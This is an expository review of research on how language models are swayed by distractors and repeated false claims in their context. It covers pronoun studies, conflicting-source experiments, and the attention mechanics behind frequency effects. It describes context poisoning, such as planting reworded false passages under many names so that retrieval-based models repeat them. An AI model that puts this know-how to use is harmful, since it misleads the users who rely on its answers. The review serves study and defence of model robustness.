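| The answer follows the more frequent name in all four cells, and deleting the relation leaves the log-odds unchanged | Frequency-based selection is the best explanation, if packing mentions into fewer sentences has the same effect |
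| The model answers Tarn before the deletion and the more frequent name after it | The model uses content when it is available and falls back on frequency when it has to guess |
| The model gives the same name after the deletion, whichever name is more frequent | The model has a default answer or a preference for that name |
| The curve falls only when the added sentences resemble the question | Interference between similar facts is more likely than counting |
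| The curve falls equally when the added mentions are spread over many people | Competing names or facts do the harm, not the frequency of one name |
| The answer changes only when the added sentences claim that Marrow did the repair | The model may be weighing repeated claims as evidence, so the result doesn't establish frequency-based selection |
| The exchanged names change the answer in one sentence form but not in another | The model probably relies on word order or distance from the verb |
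| Symbols with the same number of tokens change the slope of the curve | The names themselves contributed to the original result |

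## Results when the false answer belongs to a different fact

In most of the experiments below, the context determines the answer and the distractor comes from a different fact, so a model that gives the distractor is clearly wrong. Two pronoun studies come closest to distractor injection because they repeat one false answer a known number of times, from zero to five times as often as the true one. The other experiments add many different distractors, which helps show whether repetition causes the errors. The newest models tested date from 2025, and many are much older and smaller, so the error rates probably don't apply to the leading models of late 2026.

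### One pronoun repeated up to five times

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 models from nine families, with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to fill a gap with the correct pronoun for one person after up to five sentences about another, choosing from the forms of "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer pronoun "xe". For most models, the researchers put each candidate in the gap and took the most probable version of the text as the model's answer.

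The test used three samples of 2,160 items for each number of distractors. The samples represented all the pronouns equally, which matters because every model preferred "he" when it saw no context. Two people filled in the gaps for 600 items each, with 99.8% accuracy.

With no distractors, every model did better than the 25% expected from guessing. The encoder-only MosaicBERT got 95% right, and the much larger decoder-only OPT-66B got 83%. Adding one distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

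Decoder-only models kept getting worse as the researchers added more distractors. Encoder-only models were least accurate with one distractor and then slowly improved, though they never returned to their starting accuracy. With five distractors, MosaicBERT still got 87% right, while Llama-2-70B, which is about 500 times larger, got 37%.

Llama-2-70B had probably passed its flip ratio by then. It gave the right pronoun 37% of the time. If about 85% of its errors repeated the distractor's pronoun, a level that decoder-only models approached, it gave that pronoun about 54% of the time. The 54% is a rough estimate because the researchers calculated the share of such errors only from those with an unambiguous cause. A model that chose between the two pronouns in proportion to their mentions would have been right only 17% of the time at this ratio of mentions.

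The encoder-only results are hard to explain by counting, because accuracy rose as the false pronoun became more frequent. Sentence order may be part of the reason. The first distractor sentence introduces the other person by occupation or role and gives the pronoun, while later ones contain only the pronoun. That introduction therefore comes right before the question when there is one distractor, but four sentences further back when there are five.

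Gautam and colleagues suggest that encoder-only models can relate the two mentions of the accountant more closely because they read in both directions. They also suspect that learning to predict the next word makes decoder-only models favor recent words. Their experiments didn't test either idea. The later paper *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) looks for the causes inside the models.

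Larger models were generally more accurate with distractors than smaller ones of the same family. When they did make a mistake, they more often chose the distractor's pronoun, while smaller models more often repeated the pronoun they had chosen without context. BERT-large was an exception. With two or more distractors, its most common error was repeating its no-context choice.

Averaging over pronouns also hides a floor effect. Even without distractors, the models were significantly more accurate with "he" than with "she", and less accurate still with "they" and "xe". Every OPT and Pythia model below 2.7 billion parameters scored below chance on "xe", so a distractor could hardly lower their accuracy further.

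Asking FLAN-T5-XXL, a model with 11.3 billion parameters, to reason step by step lowered its accuracy when there were distractors, with both of the prompts tested. The model often just stated an answer instead of reasoning, and its final answer sometimes differed from that one. Training in reasoning seems to help a little more. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, reports gains from such training, but the models still scored only just above chance on the pronoun tests.

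### The same test in German

In English, a model that doesn't retain the accountant's pronoun has few other clues, but in German the article and noun can also indicate which pronoun is correct. In one item from *GRUFF*, the last sentence says that "die Tierärztin" (the female vet) doesn't work on weekends, with a gap for the pronoun. The article and noun are both feminine, so the correct pronoun is "sie" (she). Given only a sentence like this, the models chose the right masculine or feminine pronoun almost every time.

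The researchers then added the introduction and zero to five distractor sentences about another person, as in the English study. They tested four encoder-only and three decoder-only models on three samples of 2,880 items for each number of distractors. Three German speakers got 100% right on 600 items. Averaged over zero to five distractors, the models got 66.5% right for "er" (he) and 63.2% for "sie" (she). They got 66.7% right for the new gender-neutral pronoun "xier" but only 23.5% for another, "en", possibly because "en" is also a very common word ending.

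The table gives the percentage of each model's errors that repeated the distractor's pronoun. If the errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong pronouns, this percentage would be about 33%.

| Model | Type | 1 distractor | 2 distractors | 5 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBERT-base | Encoder-only | 85.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| GBERT-large | Encoder-only | 85.6 | 86.7 | 79.0 |
| mBERT | Encoder-only | 86.2 | 86.1 | 81.7 |
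| XLM-RoBERTa | Encoder-only | 81.0 | 93.4 | 84.4 |
| SauerkrautLM-8B | Decoder-only | 56.9 | 66.0 | 69.8 |
| SauerkrautLM-70B | Decoder-only | 75.2 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Decoder-only | 72.4 | 80.0 | 83.6 |

The accuracy curves had nearly the same shapes as in English. Decoder-only models got worse with each added distractor, while encoder-only models recovered slightly. The trends were the same for traditional and new pronouns.

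This makes forgetting a poor explanation for the errors with "er" and "sie". Even a model that had completely forgotten the introduction could have used the noun in the last sentence, which was enough for nearly perfect accuracy when there was no other text. Something in the distractor sentences must have caused the errors.

Decoder-only models got worse between one distractor and five. A tendency to repeat the last pronoun can't explain this decline, because it would hurt performance as much with one distractor as with five. Of the results in this section, the decline fits best with an effect of repetition.

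Each extra sentence adds a pronoun, but it also makes the other person more the topic of the text. A model might then take the missing pronoun to refer to that person, which would often be grammatical even if no human reader understood the sentence that way. To separate the two effects, a tester could keep five sentences about the other person and change only how many contain a pronoun. If accuracy still fell as the pronouns increased, the topic couldn't be the reason.

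The German study doesn't cover reasoning models, and its three decoder-only models ran in compressed 4-bit versions, which may have cost them some accuracy.

### How much harm the first rival does

Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, had already varied the number of distractors and how closely they related to the question. A typical item says "Sebastian lives in France" and asks for the capital of Sebastian's country. The researchers added up to three distractors, either facts about other people ("Rowan lives in Indonesia") or further facts about Sebastian, such as the countries he had visited. Some distractors named a country, some named a capital, and some were unrelated, such as "Rowan drives a car".

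The tests covered eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The full set had 40,928 items, built from 22 basic facts about capitals, jobs, monuments and sports. All the models got the basic items right, meaning that they gave "Paris", for example, a higher probability than any other capital in the set.

A single related distractor sharply lowered accuracy, and the second and third lowered it little further. In a few models accuracy rose again, perhaps because they had learned to give lists less weight. Unrelated distractors left accuracy very high but made "Paris" gradually less probable. *The First Drop of Ink* reports a similarly steep initial drop in accuracy in much longer contexts.

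Distractors that named a country had largely the same effect as distractors that named a capital. "Rowan lives in Indonesia" never mentions Jakarta, so the model had no mentions of the false answer to count, but the sentence introduces another country whose capital the model could give. At least in these models, a competing fact was enough to cause the harm, even when the false answer did not appear in the text.

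The position of the distractors also mattered. When the question was about the person mentioned last, so that the distractors came earlier, accuracy fell steadily, without the sharp initial drop, in every model except the smallest GPT-2. In both pronoun studies, the distractors always came between the true pronoun and the question, which is probably where they do the most harm.

These results can't be plotted against a frequency ratio. Each distractor named a different place, so no single false answer became more frequent, and "Paris" never appeared in the context. The models are also very small by current standards, but the experiment suggests that most of the large loss between r = 0 and r = 1 in the pronoun studies may come from the mere presence of a competing answer.

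### Many rivals, none of them repeated

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* includes a mathematical argument for why interference between similar facts should increase with the number of distractors. The argument assumes that the model scores every fact in the context by how well it fits the question, that the right fact's score is limited, and that each distractor's score varies at random. Even if the average distractor fits badly, adding more makes it more likely that at least one will score high enough to draw attention away from the right fact.

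If q is the chance that one distractor stays below that level, the chance that all N of them do is qᴺ. The paper's upper limit on accuracy is

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × qᴺ

where a₀ is the highest accuracy the model can have when it gives the right fact too little attention. With invented values of a₀ = 0 and q = 0.99, the limit is 90% with 10 distractors and 37% with 100. N here is the number of distractors that could be confused with the right fact. It makes no difference to the formula whether they all name Marrow or each name someone else.

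The formula simplifies by assuming that the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The researchers' measurements of attention in two small open models didn't fit those assumptions exactly, but the general idea doesn't depend on the exact curve.

The paper's best test of this uses 300 records about fictional characters, one of which gives the answer. The table shows how many answers were correct with each kind of distractor, excluding calls that failed for technical reasons.

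| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 51 of 51 | 60 of 60 |
| Other kinds of facts from the same world | 36 of 36 | 60 of 60 |
| The same kind of fact about other characters | 32 of 36 | 58 of 60 |
| The same kind of fact about characters with the same surname | 32 of 32 | 59 of 60 |

Both models answered every question correctly until the other records had the same wording as the right one ("Authoritative record: X's castle is Y"). Claude made four errors in that condition, which lowered its accuracy by 11.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 22.2), the only statistically significant drop. But more than a third of the calls to Claude failed, and the failed calls may have included the hardest items. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, showed a similar pattern, but only 72 of its 1,840 calls succeeded.

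The researchers conclude that shared format did more harm than similar names. The evidence is weak, because they didn't compare the two conditions directly. For Claude the difference was 32 of 36 against 32 of 32, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12, assuming independent answers), and for GPT-4.1 it was a single answer. The records with the same surname also used the same format, so the comparison shows only that adding a shared surname did no further measurable harm.

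The two models also seemed to fail in different ways. GPT-4.1 had to cite the record it used, and it cited the right one every time, even when its answer was wrong. Claude cited the wrong record as often as it gave a wrong answer, which looks more like a failure to find the right fact.

The paper's numeric-code task produced a much more dramatic curve, but it is an unfair test of error because the codes conflict. Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model, always read 50 distractor sentences, and the researchers replaced more and more of the neutral ones with copies of the true sentence with a different number. The last row shows how many of the 15 trials a model would get right if it picked one of the stated codes at random.

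| Conflicting codes among the 50 distractors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected from guessing | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The model did about as well as guessing allows.

In the unfair series, as in Liu's experiments with false codes, accuracy fell even though no false answer appeared more often than the true one, since each false code presumably appeared only once. If all the conflicting sentences had given the same false code, a model choosing in proportion to mentions would have had the same expected score, so the accuracy curve alone can't distinguish one repeated false code from many different ones.

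Two further experiments in the paper used more natural text. In one, GPT-4o had to find one value in passages from a novel that also contained several similar sentences with other values. It got 10 of 10 right in passages of 100 sentences and 8 of 10 in passages of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences each. Every wrong answer was one of the other values in the text. Ten trials at each length are too few to show much about how accuracy changes with passage length.

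In the other test, GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions that each required two Wikipedia paragraphs. Its accuracy was 66% with 29 paragraphs, 65% with 232, and 57% with about 3,700. The researchers also tried keeping only the 16 paragraphs that best matched the question. In the longest contexts, this selection included both necessary paragraphs for 79 of the questions. On those, accuracy was 71% with the selection and 59.5% with the full text. Removing irrelevant paragraphs evidently helped, but it also made the context far shorter, which could explain part of the gain.

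Adding documents doesn't always lower accuracy. In a small experiment with 40 questions, Gemma-3-4B-IT answered about 55% correctly with 10, 20 or 30 documents, as long as the right one came first. With 20 documents, moving the right one out of first place lowered accuracy from 52.5% to between 32.5% and 40%, so position had a larger effect than the number of other documents over this range.

### Reasoning models

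*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested how distractors affect seven models that reason at length before answering. It used 11 existing benchmarks, with 2,766 questions in each of four conditions: no distractors, random documents, a random chat history, or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The researchers removed distractors that gave away the right answer or changed it.

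These are the scores on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
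| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

The scores give the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, so they are higher than ordinary accuracy. Most of the distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, and the researchers didn't match the distractor-free prompts to that length. The random documents serve as a rough control for length, and they did less harm than the hard negatives in every model, though the gap varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly as much from random documents as from hard negatives, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2 points from random documents and 50 from hard negatives.

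The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, overstates the typical loss. Lee and colleagues averaged the 11 benchmarks with the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's lowest score was on a customer-service test, where it fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the model's overall score falls from about 48 to 27, a 45% loss, which is still very large given that the added text should make no difference.

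On BBQ, a test of social bias, the hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0% to 60.5%, while random documents lowered it only to 90.0%. The paper also misattributes the larger drop, citing it as an example of what random distractors can do.

A distractor's similarity to the question seems to matter for reasoning models much as it did for older ones. Lee and colleagues grouped distractors by similarity to the question and found that accuracy fell and reasoning became longer as similarity increased. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning probably came from the models treating similar text as useful. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also attended more to the distractor when it got simple arithmetic problems wrong than when it got them right, though this doesn't show that the attention caused the mistakes.

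Rewarding Qwen3-4B for right answers during training raised its average score with hard negatives from 24.6 to 31.5. Also rewarding it for picking out the useful information raised the score to 33.4. The extra gain is small, but it too suggests that part of the problem is choosing which text to rely on.

Lee and colleagues also increased the number of hard negatives from zero to ten and found that entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, rose steadily. The distractors weren't repetitions of one false answer, so the series doesn't measure the effect of frequency. Entropy also doesn't show which answer gained probability, since it can rise when a model becomes less certain of Tarn even if the model is no more likely to answer Marrow.

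## Results when the context repeats a false claim

Most published experiments on repetition use contradictory assertions, such as "Marrow repaired the Velm lighthouse" in a context that credits Tarn. Switching to Marrow may be reasonable in that case, so these results need a different standard from results with bare mentions.

### When frequency is good evidence

Suppose one newspaper credits Tarn with the repair and five others credit Marrow. If all the reporters investigated separately, Marrow is the better answer. But if four of the five copied the fifth, there are only two independent reports, one for each name, and the reader has no reason to prefer Marrow.

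Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a formula for how far one report should move a rational reader. If a source is right with probability s, there are k possible answers, and the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the report adds this amount to the log-odds of the answer it names over any other:

ln [s / (1 − s)] + ln (k − 1)

With s = 0.7 and only Tarn and Marrow to choose from, each independent report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 7/3. Five reports for Marrow against one for Tarn leave a net of four for Marrow, so the probability of Marrow is about 97%. If the five are copies of one report, the probability is 50%. The second term makes agreement more convincing when there are many possible answers, because independent sources then rarely make the same mistake. With ten possible repairers, two independent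 reports for Marrow against one for Tarn favor Marrow over Tarn by 21 to 1.

A model should therefore be immune to repetition only when the repeated claims are copies of one source. A model that stayed with Tarn against five independent reports would be ignoring evidence. For tests that use contradictory assertions, a recommended design is to run two series with the same number of mentions, one that repeats a single source and one that adds new sources. The frequency curve should be flat in the first series and fall in the second. Real sources are often only partly independent, since two reporters may have talked to the same witness.

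### A second source or a second copy

Schuster and colleagues used a design close to this one in their experiments on conflicting tables. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities by changing one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth. Thirteen models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two values. The tables were shown in both orders so that a preference for the first or second would cancel out. Neither value was right, so the experiment measured what influenced the models' choices, not how often they were wrong.

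The main measure is how much an answer's probability changes when the tables include source labels. If a model assigns a value 50% probability without labels and 60% when a government agency is named as its source, the source preference is 10 percentage points. When each source appeared once, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts.

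The researchers then tested one government table against three forms of social media support. The last column shows how much each form changed the average source preference compared with having one table on each side.

| Social media support | Accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables from different accounts | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table that names both accounts | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
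| One account's table, shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

If the first condition were the only one, the models would seem to follow the majority, because two accounts outnumber one agency. The other two conditions separate the effect of a second account from the effect of a second copy of the table. Adding a second account without repeating the table moved the preference by 6.2 points, and the models still favored the government. Repeating the table under the same account moved it by 30.0 points, and all the models switched to favoring social media. Once the table appeared twice, attributing the copies to different accounts added only about 4 points.

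This effect required very little repetition. The repeated value appeared twice in the tables and the government's value once, a frequency ratio of 2, or 1.5 with the answer options included. The effect was even stronger when neither value had a source, so source labels still had some influence.

In this comparison, the models may have responded to the amount of text about one version of the person, or to the repetition of a long passage, rather than to how many times the value appears. A second copy adds a whole table, while a second account adds only a username, which is easy to overlook. A useful control would repeat the social media table without the row that answers the question. If the models' answers still shifted, the number of times the value appears couldn't be the cause.

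### Prompting and further training

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of copies more than it reduced the effect of two accounts with separate tables, as it should. But it restored the original order of preference only in the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. A prompt that mentioned credibility but not repetition worked slightly less well.

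Schuster and colleagues therefore gave Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, further training. They used 1,500 conflicts about 12 entities, each in two versions, one with a repeated table and one without. A frozen copy of the original model supplied the target probabilities from the version without repetition. The model in training had to match those targets on both versions:

loss = 0.2 × (mismatch without repetition) + 0.8 × (mismatch with repetition)

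The first term keeps the original source preferences, and the second trains the model to answer as if the repeated table had appeared once. The training examples named only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies, social media accounts and 361 new entities.

The trained model also received the credibility prompt during the test. When a government table conflicted with one that had no source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for the government table also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the model kept 72.5% of it. When the conflicting table came from social media, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for the government table rose from 3.4 to 9.1. The rise suggests the method did more than remove the effect of repetition, possibly because of the prompt.

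The trained model also distinguished less between two accounts with separate tables and two accounts sharing one. That is an improvement if the second table is a copy. But the original models gave a second account little weight unless it came with another table, so a model trained this way may also give too little weight to real agreement. The training examples included repeated tables but no cases of independent agreement that the model should have followed. Obvious next steps are to add such cases and test larger models.

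Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked here. Copies are harder to recognize in a real collection of documents, and deleting every repeated claim regardless of its source would remove genuine agreement too.

### Paraphrases and different documents

Copies on the web are often reworded. Naphade compared paraphrases of one document with different documents, using paragraphs from web pages found by search and 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. In the main test, each model first answered without documents, then with up to ten documents that opposed its answer. The table shows how often the answer changed and, when it did, how many documents it took on average.

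| Model | Different documents: changed | Number needed | Paraphrases: changed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in every model, but more of them were needed. With only one or two documents, different documents changed Llama's answer more often, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade concludes that the models treat repetition as if it were consensus.

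The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. The rates come from 200 questions, so each has a margin of error of six or seven points, although all four models differ in the same direction. The test may also have run short of documents, because the dataset averages fewer than five on each side of a question, and many questions can't provide ten different opposing ones. A program can write as many paraphrases as needed, so the shortage alone could explain why paraphrases did better at higher numbers. Still, if the models had weighted paraphrases properly, the second and later ones should have changed hardly any answers.

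In this test, the documents contradicted the model's prior knowledge but not each other. Naphade ran a second test in which the context started with one document on each side and more were then added. The models changed their answers much less often than in the first test, and additional paraphrases lost influence faster than different documents did. This is closer to how a careful reader would behave, but only Llama-3.1-70B showed it consistently, and paraphrases were still sometimes more influential in the smaller models. Including a dissenting document in the context may therefore partly protect against repetition, at least in larger models.

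Asking the models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than 0.5 percentage points on average. However, they received this instruction after they had already answered, so the result provides little evidence about models that reason before answering.

Repetition seems to matter much less when nothing contradicts the claim. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave small models up to five documents that all supported the right answer to a question about a fictional event. Neither exact copies nor paraphrases significantly improved accuracy over a single document. Documents from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, improved accuracy by 17% to 47%.

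The two experiments measure different things, so this result does not contradict Naphade's. Without a rival claim, a model can fail only by not finding or understanding the answer. A fifth copy of a passage it has misunderstood is unlikely to help, though a differently written document might. With a rival claim, the model has to choose between answers, and repetition can affect its choice. Ross and colleagues also scored only written answers, so extra copies could have made the right answer more probable without changing the score.

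### Contradictions in long texts

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) tested repetition in longer and more ordinary text. They inserted three incompatible statements into Wikipedia articles cut to 5,000 words. One set named three different capitals for the invented country Xaltruvia (Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith). Each statement appeared once, twice or five times. The researchers also varied the order and spacing of the statements and the topic of the surrounding article.

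Odds ratios summarize the results. An odds ratio of 5 means that repeating a statement multiplied the odds of the model choosing it by five, compared with stating it once. The open models' choices come from answer probabilities, and the two GPT models' choices come from written answers.

| Model | Stated twice | Stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 5.6 |
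| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.8 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.5 (not significant) | 10.0 |

In most of the models, stating a claim a second time had more effect than the next three statements combined. This fits the proof that the effect of repeating a block of text levels off, though three levels of repetition are too few to show the shape of the curve. The effect also didn't grow or shrink steadily with model size.

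These numbers look more dramatic than they are, for two reasons. They record only which answer ranked first, so a small push can produce a large odds ratio when the three answers are otherwise nearly tied. They can't be converted into the slope b of the choice model. They also describe one arrangement, in which the repeated statement comes first, all the statements stand together at the beginning, and the article is about something else. For other arrangements, the reader has to multiply by further factors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the factor is 0.31 if the statements are spread evenly through the text and 0.45 if the article is on a related topic. Both together reduce the odds ratio for five statements from 63 to about 9:

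63.05 × 0.31 × 0.45 ≈ 8.8

The choice of invented names also affected the answers. In the same arrangement, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing Zequarith as the capital were only 0.08 times its odds of choosing Dralveth. This preference is larger than many of the repetition effects, so there is good reason to swap the names' roles even when both names are invented.

### Whether models report the contradiction

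None of the three capitals is correct, so the best answer is that the text contradicts itself, but the models rarely gave that answer. Across eight open models and two small GPT models, 82.6% of written answers named one candidate, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. In a later presentation, Kurfali (2026) calls this failure to report the contradiction "conflict blindness". It differs from hallucination because part of the context supports the answer, and the model leaves out the part that doesn't.

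Two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did better in a trial with 50 texts. They consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to choose. But *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on news articles that gave two different names for the same person, such as a band's original singer. The model gave only one of the names in all 2,400 trials with about 1,000 words of text, and in 2,385 of 2,400 with about 25,000 words.

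The instructions probably explain part of the difference. The prompt asked for "only the full name", and the models ran at their lowest reasoning effort setting. In a smaller set of trials without that request, models reported more of the contradictions but still did not report a large majority of them. A distractor injection test with contradictory assertions should therefore let the model say that the sources disagree.

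Models find contradictions much more reliably when told to look for them. The models Naphade tested detected over 89.8% of the conflicts when asked. But a tester can't assume that a model that recognizes a repeated claim as doubtful will ignore it when answering. Kawada and Kellis had models judge a proposed solution and, in separate trials, solve the same problem with that solution in the context. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong solutions they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them.

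### Whether a repeated claim seems truer

People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four models for a similar effect. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7, for truth in some runs and for importance, interest or sentiment in others. The last three ratings were included to detect a general effect of familiarity, which would raise all four. The experiment produced about 336,000 ratings of 100 statements.

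| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Only Gemma clearly showed the human pattern, with truth ratings rising more than any others. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every scale, and importance rose most, which looks more like an effect of familiarity. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

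The experiment can't show how much of this came from repetition, because it compared statements the model had seen five times with statements it had never seen, and included none it had seen once. One post might have raised the ratings as much as five.

The feeds also contained no competing statements, so a higher truth rating doesn't mean the model would choose the repeated statement over one that contradicts it. The results make it risky to generalize from one model to another. Bouleimen and colleagues also found that the other posts in the feeds accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements themselves.

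### False passages planted among true ones

Search results contradict each other often enough for this to matter outside experiments. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* covers 1,814 real questions, each with an average of 9.58 paragraphs retrieved from the web. For 57.2% of the questions, the paragraphs explicitly contradicted each other. The benchmark is about conflicting sources, so the share may be lower in ordinary searches.

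Anyone who plants false passages competes only with the few passages that the search step puts in the context, however many true pages exist elsewhere. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B real questions with true and false passages in ratios of 2:0, 2:1, 2:2, 1:2 and 0:2. The model tended to give the answer that more of the passages supported.

Recall, the share of the correct answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer, fell substantially even when the number of false passages added only matched the number of true ones. Across eight models, the drop ranged from 11 points in ChatGPT (the 2023 version) to 29 points in FLAN-UL2. Llama 2 7B fell from 61.9% to 42.6%. It scored 44.9% without any passages, so the mixed context was slightly worse than none. All these models are several generations old, and current models probably have different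 rates.

Jin and colleagues called the pattern majority rule, but their design can't separate the effect of a majority of sources from the effect of repeating a claim. Schuster and colleagues ran their three conditions partly to settle this, and their results suggest that repetition accounted for most of the effect.

Training Llama 2 7B on contradictory passages raised its recall to 69.8%. Recall rose to 72.4% with a method that also compares the outputs of two models, one trained to give true answers and the other to give false ones. These gains may not carry over to real attacks. ChatGPT wrote the false passages, while the true ones came from Wikipedia, so the trained models could have learned to recognize a writing style instead of evaluating the evidence.

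Naphade suggests removing duplicates, retrieving documents that disagree, and shuffling their order. Removing exact duplicates is easy, but someone who wants Marrow to get the credit can reword the claim and publish it under many names. The context would then look the same as one with many independent reports. Telling the two apart requires knowing where each claim came from, and the passages often don't include that information.

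## How counting and relational lookup work inside the model

Repetition changes many models' answers, but researchers can't tell how from the answers alone. A model could add up evidence from every mention of a name, lose track of the relevant sentence, or become more likely to produce any word it has just read. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers alter one part of the computation in models with public parameters and see how the answer changes.

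### What an attention head does

In a Transformer, every token has a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents only that token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the log-odds between them.

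An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vector of each token so far, which gives every token a score s. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens)

Finally, the head takes information from each token in proportion to that token's weight and writes the total into the current vector. Researchers can separately alter which tokens a head attends to and what it writes.

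### How mentions compete in one head

Consider a simplified head that attends only to names. Each mention of Marrow scores s. Each mention of Tarn scores s + g, because the head responds to Tarn's connection with the repair. With T mentions of Tarn and D of Marrow,

Tarn's share of the weight = T × exp(s + g) / [T × exp(s + g) + D × exp(s)]

Dividing the top and bottom by T × exp(s) gives

Tarn's share = e^g / (e^g + r)

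This is the earlier choice model with a = g and b = 1. With g = 4, e^g is about 54.6, so Tarn's share is again 84.5% at r = 10 and 50% at r of about 55.

A head that responds to content can therefore still favor a name because it appears more often. This head gives each Tarn mention almost 55 times the weight of a Marrow mention, but enough Marrow mentions together outweigh it. The head doesn't count mentions, and frequency matters only because their weights add up. If g were 10, the two names would tie at about 22,000 Marrow mentions per Tarn mention, which hardly any real context would reach, so the effect of frequency depends heavily on the size of g.

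Tarn's share also depends on which mentions get the bonus. In the recommended series of 24 sentences, Tarn has two mentions, and only one is about the repair. If only that one gets the bonus, Tarn's share is (e^g + 1)/(e^g + 1 + D), which is 73.5% with 20 Marrow sentences. Adding two more irrelevant Tarn sentences, as in the extra context recommended earlier, halves r but raises the share only to 74.2%, while the choice model predicts 91.6%.

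### What the simplified head leaves out

The share of attention a head gives to a name shifts the log-odds of that answer but doesn't set its probability. Suppose a head adds 5 to the log-odds of Tarn when all its attention is on Tarn, and subtracts 5 when all of it is on Marrow. If the rest of the model adds 6, Tarn stays ahead however many times Marrow appears, because this head can't subtract more than 5.

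Real scores also vary between mentions and with the surrounding text. Gao and colleagues measured them in the 1% to 2% of heads that do most to retrieve information from the context. A token in a misleading passage had about 340 times the weight of a token in easy filler, but the ratio fell to about 60 when 90% of the passages were misleading.

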